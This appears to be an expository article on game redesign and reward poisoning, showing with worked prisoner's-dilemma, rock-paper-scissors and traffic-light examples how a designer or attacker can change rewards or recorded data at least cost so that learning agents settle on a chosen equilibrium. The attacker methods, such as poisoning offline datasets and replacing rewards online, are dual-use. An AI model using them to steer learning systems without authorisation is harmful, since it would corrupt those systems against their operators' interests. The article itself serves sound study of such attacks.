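# Changing rewards so that learning agents settle on a chosen equilibrium

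## The problem: rewards, learning agents and a chosen outcome

Game redesign means changing the rewards in a game so that the agents learning to play it settle on a joint behaviour that an outsider has chosen. The agents might be trading programs, driverless cars or people. Each tries to earn as much reward as it can, and none of them sets the rewards. The outsider is called the designer, or the attacker if the aim is hostile. Researchers usually call the hostile case reward poisoning.

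The problem comes partly from economics. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) studied how a reliable outsider who cannot change a game's rules could steer its players by promising them money for certain outcomes. They assumed that the players know the game. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) studied agents who must learn the game from the rewards they receive, and let the designer lower rewards as well as raise them. Other researchers have since studied the problem in games with many steps and with agents who learn from recorded data. Most of the evidence consists of theorems and small simulated games.

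### Games and equilibria

A normal-form game is a one-shot game written as a table. It has n agents, a list of actions for each agent, and a reward for each agent under every joint action (a combination of one action per agent). The prisoner's dilemma is a small example with two agents and two actions each. The first number in each cell is the row agent's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
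|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

One action strictly dominates another when it earns an agent more whatever the other agents do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. When every agent has an action that dominates all its other actions, the joint action in which they all play those actions is a dominant strategy equilibrium. Mutual defection is one, although both agents would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

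Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition because it only covers the case in which the other agents keep to their part. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action, or more generally a joint policy, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. It is strict if every such deviation leaves the deviating agent worse off. Agents may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to several actions. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third.

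The two concepts rest on different assumptions about the agents. An agent plays its Nash equilibrium strategy because it expects the others to play theirs, and that expectation is hard to justify when there are several equilibria. An agent can avoid dominated actions without any expectation about what the others will do. Monderer and Tennenholtz treat the avoidance of dominated actions as the one assumption that any reasonable account of rationality would include.

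### The designer's problem

Suppose a designer wants both prisoners to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then the target profile (in games of several steps, the target policy), and to install it is to change the rewards so that it becomes the equilibrium the agents are likely to play. Write R° for the original rewards, R for the new ones and C(R, R°) for the design cost, some measure of how much has changed. The designer's problem is:

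minimise C(R, R°)

subject to: the target is the equilibrium the agents will play under R, and every reward in R lies between −b and b.

The bound b is needed because a reward far outside the usual range may be impossible to provide or may reveal an attacker. Most of the difficulty is in the other constraint, because it depends on which equilibrium the agents will play. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) require the target to be the only equilibrium of the new game, so that the agents reach it whatever method they use to solve the game.

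If the target only has to be strictly better, there may be no smallest change to the rewards that achieves this, because a lead of 0.1 can always shrink to 0.01. The usual remedy is to require the target to be better by at least a margin ι (iota). Here the margin is 1.

In the original table, an agent facing a cooperator gains 2 by defecting. The designer can lower the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2, so that cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. This changes the rewards by 3 for each agent, or 6 in total. No smaller total gives this margin, since the gap between each agent's two rewards has to move by 3. Mutual cooperation is now a strict Nash equilibrium, but mutual defection is one too, because an agent facing a defector still earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

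To deal with that, the designer can also raise the reward for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 2. This adds 2 per agent and brings the cost to 10.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns exactly 1 more than defection in both columns, so it is dominant, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium left.

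So far, the target has been taken as given. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states a wider version in which the designer also chooses the target, trading off how predictable the agents' behaviour will be, how much the designer values that behaviour, and what the change costs. For example, a designer might insist on dominance and value mutual cooperation at 12, mutual defection at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. Mutual cooperation is then worth 12 − 10 = 2 after costs, while mutual defection is worth 3 with no change, so the designer should leave the prisoners' rewards as they are.

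### Why several learners are harder than one

Poisoning a single learner is simpler. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard setting, in which the attacker alters the reward function and the agent adopts the target policy because it optimises the altered rewards. If one of the prisoners always cooperates, for example, the other compares a reward of 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and the attacker can make it cooperate by lowering the 5 to 2.

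With two learners, that comparison shifts as the other agent changes. Let q be the share of rounds in which the other agent cooperates. After the 6-point change, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so the two are equal at q = 1/2. If the other agent cooperates 80% of the time, an agent earns 2.4 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting, and will learn to cooperate. If the other agent cooperates 20% of the time, the figures are 0.6 and 1.2, and the same agent will learn to defect under the same rewards. There is also a third equilibrium, in which both agents cooperate with probability 1/2.

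When the other agents hold their behaviour fixed, treating them as part of the environment is exact, so single-agent methods can be reused. This approach fails when the other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains both cases in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) simulates agents that learn separately in a setting with several equilibria. The agents tended to drift to the socially worse equilibrium, but they found the best one more often when their rewards included a bonus for cooperation. Finding it more often may be enough for a well-meaning designer, but it doesn't meet the requirements of the optimisation problem above.

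Wu's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, adds two complications. Some equilibria are hard to compute or require the agents to coordinate, so a designer can make the target an equilibrium and the agents may still be unable to find it. A game's only equilibrium can also be mixed, meaning that at least one agent must randomize, whereas a single learner always has an optimal policy without randomness.

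### Games with several steps

A Markov game runs over several steps. At each step the agents see the current state and act at the same time, and their joint action determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for each state and step.

An agent in such a game has to care about where an action leads as well as what it pays at once. The Q value combines the two. For agent i, state s and joint action a,

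Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_i(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each of them, and V_i(s′) is what agent i can expect to earn from there on if everyone follows the policy in question. Put Q values in place of rewards in the table for one state and step, and the result is an ordinary one-shot game, the stage game.

Give the prisoners a second step with nothing left to decide, in which each collects 3 if both cooperated and 1 otherwise. The first-step table of Q values is then:

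| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

An agent no longer gains by defecting on a cooperator, since both actions lead to 6. To make mutual cooperation a strict Nash equilibrium with margin 1, a designer now has to change rewards by only 2 in total instead of 6. The designer can either lower each agent's 5 to 4 at the first step or raise each agent's 3 to 4 at the second.

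An equilibrium is Markov perfect if it holds in every stage game, including those the agents would never reach by following it. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) uses the most demanding combination. Each agent's target action must beat each of its alternatives by at least ι at every state and step, whatever the other agents do.

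### How the agents learn

Some agents learn offline, using only a fixed record of past play. In the reward-poisoning setting of Wu and colleagues, the dataset consists of many episodes, and each entry holds a state, the joint action and the rewards. Every agent sees all the states and actions but only its own rewards. The agents work out their policies separately and then act together.

The simplest such agent estimates the reward for a joint action by averaging the rewards in the matching entries. A more careful agent puts a confidence interval around that average, with a half-width ρ (rho) that is typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of entries. A game is plausible if all its rewards fall within these intervals. A designer who does not know which plausible game an agent will solve can aim for a dataset that makes the target the solution of every one.

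Much then depends on coverage, meaning which combinations of state and joint action appear in the data. If both prisoners always defected in the recorded games, three of the four joint actions are missing, and editing the recorded rewards cannot provide evidence about cooperation.

Other agents learn online, by playing the game for T rounds and adjusting as they go. The common assumption is that they are no-regret learners. Regret compares what an agent earned with what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

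Regret_i(T) = max over actions x of Σ r_i(x, others' actions in round t) − Σ r_i(own action in round t, others' actions in round t),

with both sums running over the T rounds. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Ma and colleagues use an algorithm called EXP3.P, whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T. They also point out an oddity in the definition. Had the agent really played x throughout, the others would probably have reacted, and the formula ignores this.

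The average play of no-regret learners generally approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint actions that no agent would abandon for one fixed action. These need not be Nash equilibria. After the 6-point change, two prisoners who always defect have no regret, because each earns 1 a round and would have earned 0 by always cooperating. Two prisoners who both cooperate in half their rounds and both defect in the other half also have no regret, because they average 2 a round and either fixed action would have earned 1.5. After the 10-point change, every defection adds exactly 1 to an agent's regret, so agents whose regret grows as the square root of T can defect in only about that many rounds.

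### What the designer may know and touch

In the simplest case, the designer knows the game and publishes a new payoff table, leaving the agents, their actions and the transition probabilities unchanged. Han and colleagues contrast this with mechanism design, the branch of economics in which a planner can invent new rules and must deal with players' private information. Their designer does not invent rules or deal with private information, and cannot revise the table once play has begun.

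An attacker who poisons a dataset reads all of it and changes the rewards, but not the states or actions. The attacker doesn't need to know the agents' algorithm. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) use the term "theory of mind" for the set of games the attacker believes the agents will consider after seeing the poisoned data. An approximate set is enough, as long as it contains the games the agents actually consider.

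When agents learn online, the designer can change the rewards each round. The designer in Ma and colleagues' paper knows the original game and how fast the agents' regret grows, and commits to a table of losses before each round. Each agent sees only its own resulting losses. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who can replace each reward from the environment before it reaches the agents. In a stronger version, the attacker can also override the agents' actions.

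These settings differ in whether the agents actually receive the new rewards. Under a published table, a prisoner who defects on a cooperator does get 2. Under a poisoned dataset, the agents cooperate because the records list that reward as 2, but the game they go on to play still gives 5.

### Counting the cost

The figures of 6 and 10 are the total changes to every cell of the table for every agent, with each change counted once. This measure suits a designer who publishes a new table and for whom each altered entry means a concession or a political fight. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the total can grow with it.

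For a dataset, the usual measure is the total change to all recorded rewards (the L1 distance), which depends on the number of entries. If each of the four joint actions appears ten times and the agents average the recorded rewards, lowering one average by 3 requires a total change of 30. The 6-point redesign then requires a total change of 60, and the 10-point redesign requires 100.

In repeated play, it can make more sense to charge the designer only for changes to the rewards of outcomes that occur. Taxes and subsidies work this way, and Ma and colleagues count the cost the same way, although they note that a designer might instead have to pay for every proposed change in every round. Both redesigns so far leave the reward for mutual cooperation at 3, so the designer pays nothing in rounds when both prisoners cooperate, even though it has promised a higher reward for cooperating with a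 defector. It pays only when an agent defects, either while still learning or by mistake.

In a third redesign, the designer could raise the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 instead of lowering the 5. This example shows how much the counts can differ.

| Redesign | Is cooperation dominant? | One-time change to the table | Change to a dataset, ten entries per cell | Paid per round of mutual cooperation |
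|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 5 to 2 | No | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Lower 5 to 2 and raise 0 to 2 | Yes | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Raise 3 to 6 | No | 6 | 60 | 6 |

Raising the 3 and lowering the 5 are equal by the first two measures. But over a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, raising the 3 adds 6,000 to the total reward given out, while lowering the 5 adds nothing.

### Benign and hostile uses

The optimisation problem is the same whether the designer's intentions are good or bad. In a benign example from their paper on modifying Markov games, Wu and colleagues imagine two firms that bottle water from the same spring. Each can pollute or take care not to. SpringRow has a filter that can handle one polluter but not two, and SpringCol has no filter. If exactly one firm pollutes, only SpringRow's water is acceptable, so it takes the whole market. Otherwise they split the market. SpringRow's payoff, measured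 as its advantage over SpringCol, is 1 when exactly one firm pollutes and 0 otherwise. SpringCol's payoff is the negative of SpringRow's, so the game is zero-sum. In its only equilibrium, each firm pollutes half the time.

A government wants neither firm to pollute. It can fine any polluter and give the money to the other firm. If the fine exceeds 1, the only equilibrium is for both firms to produce cleanly. This rule changes two entries in the table, each by the size of the fine. Fining only SpringRow, and only when it is the sole polluter, produces the same equilibrium at half the one-time cost. Under either rule, the government collects nothing while both firms comply.

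The hostile case is another prisoner's dilemma, which Ma and colleagues write in losses: 2 each if both prisoners stay silent, 4 each if both inform, and 1 for a lone informer whose partner then suffers 5. Without interference, both inform. A mafia boss who wants silence raises the lone informer's loss to 2.5 and cuts the betrayed partner's to 1.5. Each prisoner then loses at least 0.5 less by staying silent, whatever the other does. These changes total 10 across the table, when 6 would have secured the same margin. The boss has little reason to mind, because the loss for joint silence stays at 2 and the changes apply only in rounds when exactly one prisoner informs.

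## Choosing which kind of equilibrium to install

The mafia boss made silence dominant, so each prisoner could choose it without guessing what the other would do. A designer who assumes more about the agents has fewer conditions to satisfy, but the target equilibrium fails if the assumptions are wrong.

### What each equilibrium assumes

A strict Nash equilibrium works only if each agent expects the others to play their part. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a designer can create this expectation by publishing the new rewards and recommending the target. The agents can then check for themselves that deviating alone would lower their reward. For an agent that believes the others will comply, the only best response is to comply too. If nobody makes a recommendation, or the agents ignore it, they may settle on some other equilibrium, so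 the designer needs to make the target the only one.

Agents can also coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose a traffic light tells one of two drivers to go and the other to stop, with each driver going half the time. The light produces a correlated equilibrium if neither driver gains by disobeying after seeing their own signal. The weaker coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that neither driver would gain by committing to one fixed action before seeing the signal.

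Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to show that a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated one. The game's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium, but it has many coarse correlated equilibria. In one of them, the players always show the same sign, using each sign a third of the time. Both average 0, and a player who switched to Rock in every round would still average 0. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who knew that Rock was coming could win with Paper.

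A target that is the only coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore also the only correlated equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium.

### In zero-sum games, strict means unique

Suppose a designer wants both players of rock-paper-scissors to choose Rock, with a margin of 1. The designer can change the row player's payoff for Rock against Paper from −1 to 1, and for Paper against Rock from 1 to −1. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the negative of each.

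| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Either player now loses 1 by switching away from Rock while the other keeps playing it, so the target is a strict Nash equilibrium. Rock is not strictly dominant, since Scissors does equally well against Paper, but the game has no other equilibrium.

To see why, let v be the row player's payoff at the target (0 here), and take any coarse correlated equilibrium. Let m be the row player's average payoff in it, and let p_row and p_col be the probabilities that each player does something other than Rock. By always playing Rock, the row player would get v whenever the column player chose Rock and at least v + ι otherwise. In equilibrium this switch cannot be an improvement, so m is at least v + ι × p_col. By always playing Rock, the column player would hold the row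 player to v, or to at most v − ι whenever the row player left Rock. That switch cannot be an improvement either, so

v + ι × p_col ≤ m ≤ v − ι × p_row.

Both probabilities must then be zero. The same argument works for any strict pure equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Han and colleagues state the result for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

The margin ι also limits how often learners can leave the target. Over T rounds, the total number of times the row and column players leave it, counting each player separately, is at most the sum of their regrets divided by ι. If each has a regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds and ι is 1, they have left the target at most 100 times between them.

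The converse also holds. Suppose Paper also earned the row player 0 against Rock, making the target a non-strict Nash equilibrium. The row player could then sometimes play Paper without lowering its payoff. If the column player strictly prefers Rock against Rock, it will still choose Rock when the share of Paper is small enough, so the mixture is a second equilibrium. When both players have ties, strict complementarity, a standard theorem about linear programs, still implies that a second equilibrium exists.

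A pure target is the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game exactly when it is strict. Wu and colleagues prove this in their paper on faking a Nash equilibrium and extend it to Markov games, where the target must be strict in the stage game at every state and step. The designer can therefore rule out every other equilibrium, including mixed ones, by making the target strict. In rock-paper-scissors, if the target is for both players to choose Rock, checking this takes only four payoff comparisons. The payoffs when neither player chooses Rock don't matter.

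### Why general-sum games are different

The argument depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. If the column player loses by leaving the target, the row player must gain, which is why Rock guarantees the row player at least v. In a general-sum game, a deviation can hurt both players. After the 6-point redesign of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator loses 1, but the cooperator drops from 3 to 0. So cooperating does not guarantee 3, and mutual defection remains as a second strict equilibrium.

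Han and colleagues get around this by making the target dominant, which makes it unique under every concept discussed here. They note that dominance is more than uniqueness requires. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out exactly what is required for a pure target a* to be the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Their condition amounts to the existence of positive weights w_i, one per agent, such that

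Σ w_i × [R_i(a) − R_i(a*_i, others' actions in a)] < 0 for every joint action a other than a*.

Each bracket compares what agent i earns under a with what it would earn by switching alone to its target action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain on average by always playing its target action, so every bracket averages at least zero. The weighted sum must then also average at least zero, which is impossible if the agents ever leave the target.

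In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer can save 2 points by changing the 6-point redesign so that only the row agent's reward for cooperating with a defector rises from 0 to 2.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is dominant for the row agent. The column agent would still rather defect against a defector, but the row agent won't defect. With a weight of 2 on the row agent and 1 on the column agent, the weighted sum is −2 when only the row agent defects, −1 when only the column agent does, and −1 when both do. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The cost is 8 instead of 10, but the designer has to rely on the column agent to learn, or work out, that the row agent will cooperate.

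Even a dominant-strategy equilibrium can fail to hold when agents act through an intermediary. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also consider this case, in which a cartel or a platform, for example, acts on the agents' behalf and can turn the others against anyone who leaves. In the 10-point redesign, such an intermediary could keep the agents at an outcome where exactly one of them defects, because both earn 2 there and neither can guarantee itself more against hostile play.

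### What learning agents reach

Agents that learn by trial and error may never receive a recommendation. No-regret learning alone guarantees only that their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so they may never reach a target that is one of several Nash equilibria, such as mutual cooperation after the 6-point redesign. Some coarse correlated equilibria even consist entirely of strictly dominated actions (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016, *Exponentially Fast Convergence to (Strict) Equilibrium via Hedging*).

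Cohen and colleagues get stronger results by studying one no-regret algorithm, Hedge. Each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, it multiplies the payoff each action would have earned by a step size γ and adds the result to that action's score. It then picks actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their scores, so it soon becomes much more likely to pick actions that have done well.

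Suppose the agents start close enough to a strict Nash equilibrium, see their exact expected payoffs and keep γ constant. After t rounds, the distance between their mixed strategies and the equilibrium is at most

C × e^(−aγt).

C depends on where the agents start, and a can be set to the smallest loss an agent takes by deviating alone, so the designer's margin ι sets the speed of convergence. With a margin of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the distance falls tenfold about every 23 rounds. Adding agents or actions can increase C, but it doesn't lower this rate.

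Noise makes convergence less certain, because a run of unlucky observations can push the agents away from the target permanently. Cohen and colleagues show that agents who start nearby still converge with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided their steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate, such as in proportion to 1/t^β for any β between 1/2 and 1. Their distance from the target then shrinks roughly as e^(−ct^(1−β)) for a constant c, which is slower than with constant steps but still fast.

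Cohen and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting point if the target is a equilibrium they call globally strict. For a pure target, this condition is the weighted inequality above with all the weights equal. Every strict pure equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game satisfies it, and so does mutual cooperation after the 10-point redesign. The 8-point redesign fails it because, with equal weights, the sum at mutual defection is exactly 0. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Hedge with exact payoffs and a constant step size still reaches the target from any start in the 8-point redesign. The row agent learns to cooperate whatever the column agent does, and the column agent then earns more by cooperating too.

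The starting point can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose both prisoners begin by cooperating 1% of the time, with exact payoffs and a step size of 0.1. After the 10-point redesign, the log-odds of cooperating rise by 0.1 every round, so each prisoner cooperates half the time after 46 rounds and 99% of the time after 92. After the 6-point redesign, prisoners who start the same way settle on mutual defection.

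These convergence theorems assume that agents find out what every action would have earned, so they don't cover learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, such as the EXP3.P agents of Ma and colleagues. The limit based on regret does cover them, since it makes no assumption about how agents learn.

### Targets that involve randomness

The targets so far have all been single joint actions. McMahan and colleagues ask which random behaviours a designer could turn into strict equilibria if they could choose the rewards freely.

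An agent that randomises between two actions in a Nash equilibrium gets the same expected reward from both, so it loses nothing by always playing one of them.

Under correlated equilibrium, whether rewards can make agents strictly prefer to follow their recommendations depends on what each recommendation reveals about the other agents. At the crossing, "go" means that the other driver is stopping and "stop" means that the other driver is going, so rewards can make a driver strictly prefer to obey both signals. If each driver's signal came from a separate coin flip, a driver would have the same belief about the other driver after either signal. Rewards could not then make the driver strictly prefer to obey both, because going would have to be both better and worse than stopping under the same belief. McMahan and colleagues prove that rewards can make a behaviour a strict correlated equilibrium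 exactly when, for every agent, any two actions it might be told to play imply different distributions of the others' actions.

The proof also supplies the rewards. Write σ_ij for the distribution of the others' actions when agent i's recommendation is j, treated as a vector of length ‖σ_ij‖. Then set

R_i(j, others' actions) = σ_ij(others' actions) / ‖σ_ij‖.

An agent that plays k when its recommendation is j loses ‖σ_ij‖ × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between σ_ij and σ_ik. This loss is positive unless the two distributions are the same. At the crossing, the formula gives each driver a reward of 1 when exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise, and a driver who disobeys loses 1.

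Coarse correlated equilibrium is less demanding. An agent needs either a single recommended action or at least two that come with different distributions over the other agents' actions. Suppose one driver has separate signals for "go fast" and "go slowly", both of which mean that the other driver is stopping. No rewards can make the first driver strictly prefer to obey both signals, but following the light can still be strictly better than any fixed action chosen in advance.

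A computer can check these conditions with simple loops. For correlated equilibrium, it compares every pair of an agent's recommended actions, and for coarse correlated equilibrium, it goes through the joint actions once per agent. In a Markov game, it's enough for the target to pass the check in every stage game.

To find the cheapest suitable rewards, McMahan and colleagues use a linear program. For a coarse correlated target σ it is:

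minimise C(R)

subject to: Σ σ(a) × [R_i(a) − R_i(x, others' actions in a)] ≥ ι for every agent i and fixed action x, and every reward lies between −b and b.

The sum is over all joint actions a, except the target action when the target x is pure. Because the target is given in advance, every constraint is linear in the rewards. The designer can minimise the total change to the reward table, or the change weighted by how often the agents visit each entry under the target policy. If there are no original rewards to preserve, the designer can instead maximise the agents' total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent.

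For a Markov game, one larger program handles all the steps together. Working backwards one step at a time would fix the later rewards without accounting for their effect on earlier choices. In the two-step prisoner's dilemma, for example, raising a second-step reward was among the smallest changes that could deter defection at the first step. A backward procedure would miss this option and, if the reward bounds were tight, might find no solution even when one exists.

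McMahan and colleagues also consider boundedly rational agents, who are willing to choose any option within ε of their best. The margin must then exceed ε. For a pure Nash target, the largest possible margin is 2b, which comes from a reward of b for the target and −b for everything else, so the designer can succeed only if ε is below 2b. For a correlated target, the designer can succeed if ε is at most b times the smallest value of ‖σ_ij‖ × (1 − cos θ).

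That value can be small if the recommendations reveal little. It is 1 for the ordinary traffic light, but it would be only about 0.055 if the other driver stopped 60% of the time after "go" and 40% of the time after "stop". With rewards between −5 and 5, the construction would then work for ε up to about 0.28. In a Markov game, the largest ε the construction can handle is also divided by the number of steps.

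No reward can prevent very small deviations from a pure target, because an agent that follows the target 99% of the time loses only 1% of the margin. McMahan and colleagues exclude such deviations for Nash and correlated equilibrium, but don't need to for coarse correlated targets that meet their condition on differing distributions.

The larger weakness of a correlated target is that it can't be the only equilibrium, because the game always has a Nash equilibrium as well. Under the rewards for the crossing, one such equilibrium is for one driver always to go and the other always to stop, and learners without a traffic light might well settle on it.

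An equilibrium in which agents randomise independently can be unique, but it is rarely the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that when a game's only coarse correlated equilibrium is mixed, exactly two agents randomise, each over two actions, in a game like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Wu and colleagues show how to make some mixed targets the only Nash equilibrium of a known zero-sum game, though this generally fails when the agents estimate the game from data.

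### Comparing the options

If the designer doesn't know how the agents learn, the safest choice short of dominance is to make the target the only coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, making the target a strict Nash equilibrium is enough to do this. In other games, strictness alone is reasonable only if the agents will follow a recommendation or start near the target.

The table gives the number of inequalities for a one-shot game with n agents and A actions each. In a Markov game, they must hold at every state and step. With ten agents and two actions each, dominance requires 5,120 inequalities, a unique coarse correlated equilibrium requires 1,023, and a strict Nash equilibrium requires 10.

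| Solution concept | Assumption on agents | Targets allowed | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | They avoid actions that always earn less | Pure | n(A − 1)A^(n−1) |
| Strict Nash | Each expects the others to play the target | Pure | n(A − 1) |
| Unique Nash, two-player zero-sum | They play some Nash equilibrium | Pure, or mixed if the game is known | 2(A − 1) for a pure target |
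| Unique Nash, general-sum | They play some Nash equilibrium | Pure or mixed | No simple list, but dominance is sufficient |
| Strict correlated | They receive recommendations and expect the others to obey | Pure, or mixed if every recommendation reveals something different | At most nA(A − 1) |
| Strict coarse correlated | They decide whether to obey before seeing their recommendation | Pure, or mixed if at least two of each randomising agent's recommendations differ in what they reveal | At most nA |
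| Unique coarse correlated | They are no-regret learners | Pure, apart from cases like matching pennies | A^n − 1 for given weights |

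## Changing a known game at least cost

A player who randomises in equilibrium earns the same from every action it uses, so a mixed target can't be a strict Nash equilibrium. It can still be the only equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but the designer needs a different test for this. Wu and colleagues provide one in their paper on modifying Markov games and use it to find the lowest-cost redesign. The designer chooses a pure or mixed target and can also set limits on the game's value, which is the row player's average payoff in equilibrium. A zero-sum game is fair when its value is 0.

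The method assumes that both players know the new payoffs exactly, which matters most for mixed targets. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) explain in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that errors in the payoffs can shift the probabilities of a mixed equilibrium even when the players still use the same actions. Small enough errors leave a strict pure equilibrium unchanged, because it has no probabilities to shift. Players who estimate the game from noisy data will usually play a mixed target only approximately, though they can get closer as they collect more data.

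### When a mixed target is the only equilibrium

Let R be the matrix of payoffs to the row player; the column player gets the negative of each. The target is a mix p for the row player and q for the column player, with supports I and J, and v is the value. Write (Rq)_i for the row player's average payoff from action i against q, and (pᵀR)_j for its average payoff from p when the column player chooses j. The target is the only Nash equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

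1. Used actions tie: (Rq)_i = v for every i in I, and (pᵀR)_j = v for every j in J.
2. Unused actions do worse: (Rq)_i < v for every i outside I, and (pᵀR)_j > v for every j outside J.
3. The matrix M = [R_IJ, −1; 1ᵀ, 0] is invertible.

In the third condition, R_IJ is the part of R where both players use actions in their supports, 1 is a column of ones, and the semicolon separates the upper rows of M from its last row.

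If the first condition fails, one action the player uses earns more than another. The player can gain by shifting probability towards it, so the target isn't an equilibrium.

A tie alone can make the second condition fail. In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the row player may also sit out and get 0.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
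| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |
| **Sit out** | 0 | 0 |

If both players flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing. But sitting out also earns the row player 0, so the players would still be in equilibrium if it sat out some or all of the time. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) proves in general that an equilibrium is never the only one if an unused action earns exactly the value of the game.

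The third condition rules out other equilibria that use the same actions. Suppose each player can show Heads with either hand, and the target is left-hand Heads a quarter of the time, right-hand Heads a quarter of the time and Tails otherwise. The first two conditions hold. But the choice of hand doesn't affect the payoffs, so the players could split their Heads between the two hands in any proportion and still be in equilibrium. M has identical rows for the two hands, so it is not invertible.

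M comes from the equations that the column player's mix has to satisfy. To keep the row player indifferent among its used actions, q and v must solve

R_IJ q − v1 = 0 and 1ᵀq = 1,

and M is the matrix of this system. If M is invertible, the system has only one solution.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient also uses a special property of zero-sum games. If p′ and q′ form a second equilibrium, then p and q′ form one too. Since q′ is a best reply to p, the second condition confines it to actions in J. Since p is a best reply to q′, every action in I earns v against q′. So q′ solves the same equations as q and must equal it. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that p′ equals p.

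For a pure target, M is a two-by-two matrix whose determinant is always 1, so the third condition always holds and the test only has to check strictness.

A designer who changes a game at least cost can't assume that the new game has a unique equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) cites the standard result that a zero-sum game has one if its payoffs are random draws from a continuous distribution, but the payoffs of a least-cost redesign are not random draws. In the matching pennies example, the designer would lower the payoff for sitting out by as little as possible, which leaves the game close to a tie.

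### Which targets are possible

M has a row for each action the row player uses and a column for each action the column player uses, plus one extra row and one extra column. Only a square matrix can be invertible, so both players must use the same number of actions.

In another version of matching pennies, the row player can no longer sit out, but the column player can quit, in which case the row player loses 1/2. The column player does best by always quitting. If the row player plays Heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, the column player gains nothing by switching to Heads or Tails, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* describes adding a column of equal payoffs as a general way to build games with many equilibria. If a designer wanted the row player to flip a fair coin while the column player always quit, no choice of payoffs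 could make that the only equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable game exists exactly when the supports are the same size and the designer's limits allow some value strictly between −b and b. The value can't be b itself. For a mixed target, the row player could average b only if every payoff within the supports were b, and then M would not be invertible. For a pure target, the column player's other actions would have to give the row player more than b.

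To prove that these requirements are enough, Wu and colleagues construct a game for every allowed target, which they call extended rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each player uses k actions, where k is at least 2, and number them from 0 to k − 1. The payoffs E_ij to the row player are:

- −c/(p_i q_j) if j is the action after i, going back to 0 after k − 1
- c/(p_i q_j) if j is two after i
- 0 for all other pairs of used actions
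- −1 if only the row player uses an action outside its support, 1 if only the column player does, and 0 if both do

The constant c is the smallest of the products p_i q_j in the first two lines, which keeps every payoff between −1 and 1. For a pure target, the payoff at the target is 0 and the last line defines the other payoffs. If both players use three actions equally often, the result is ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

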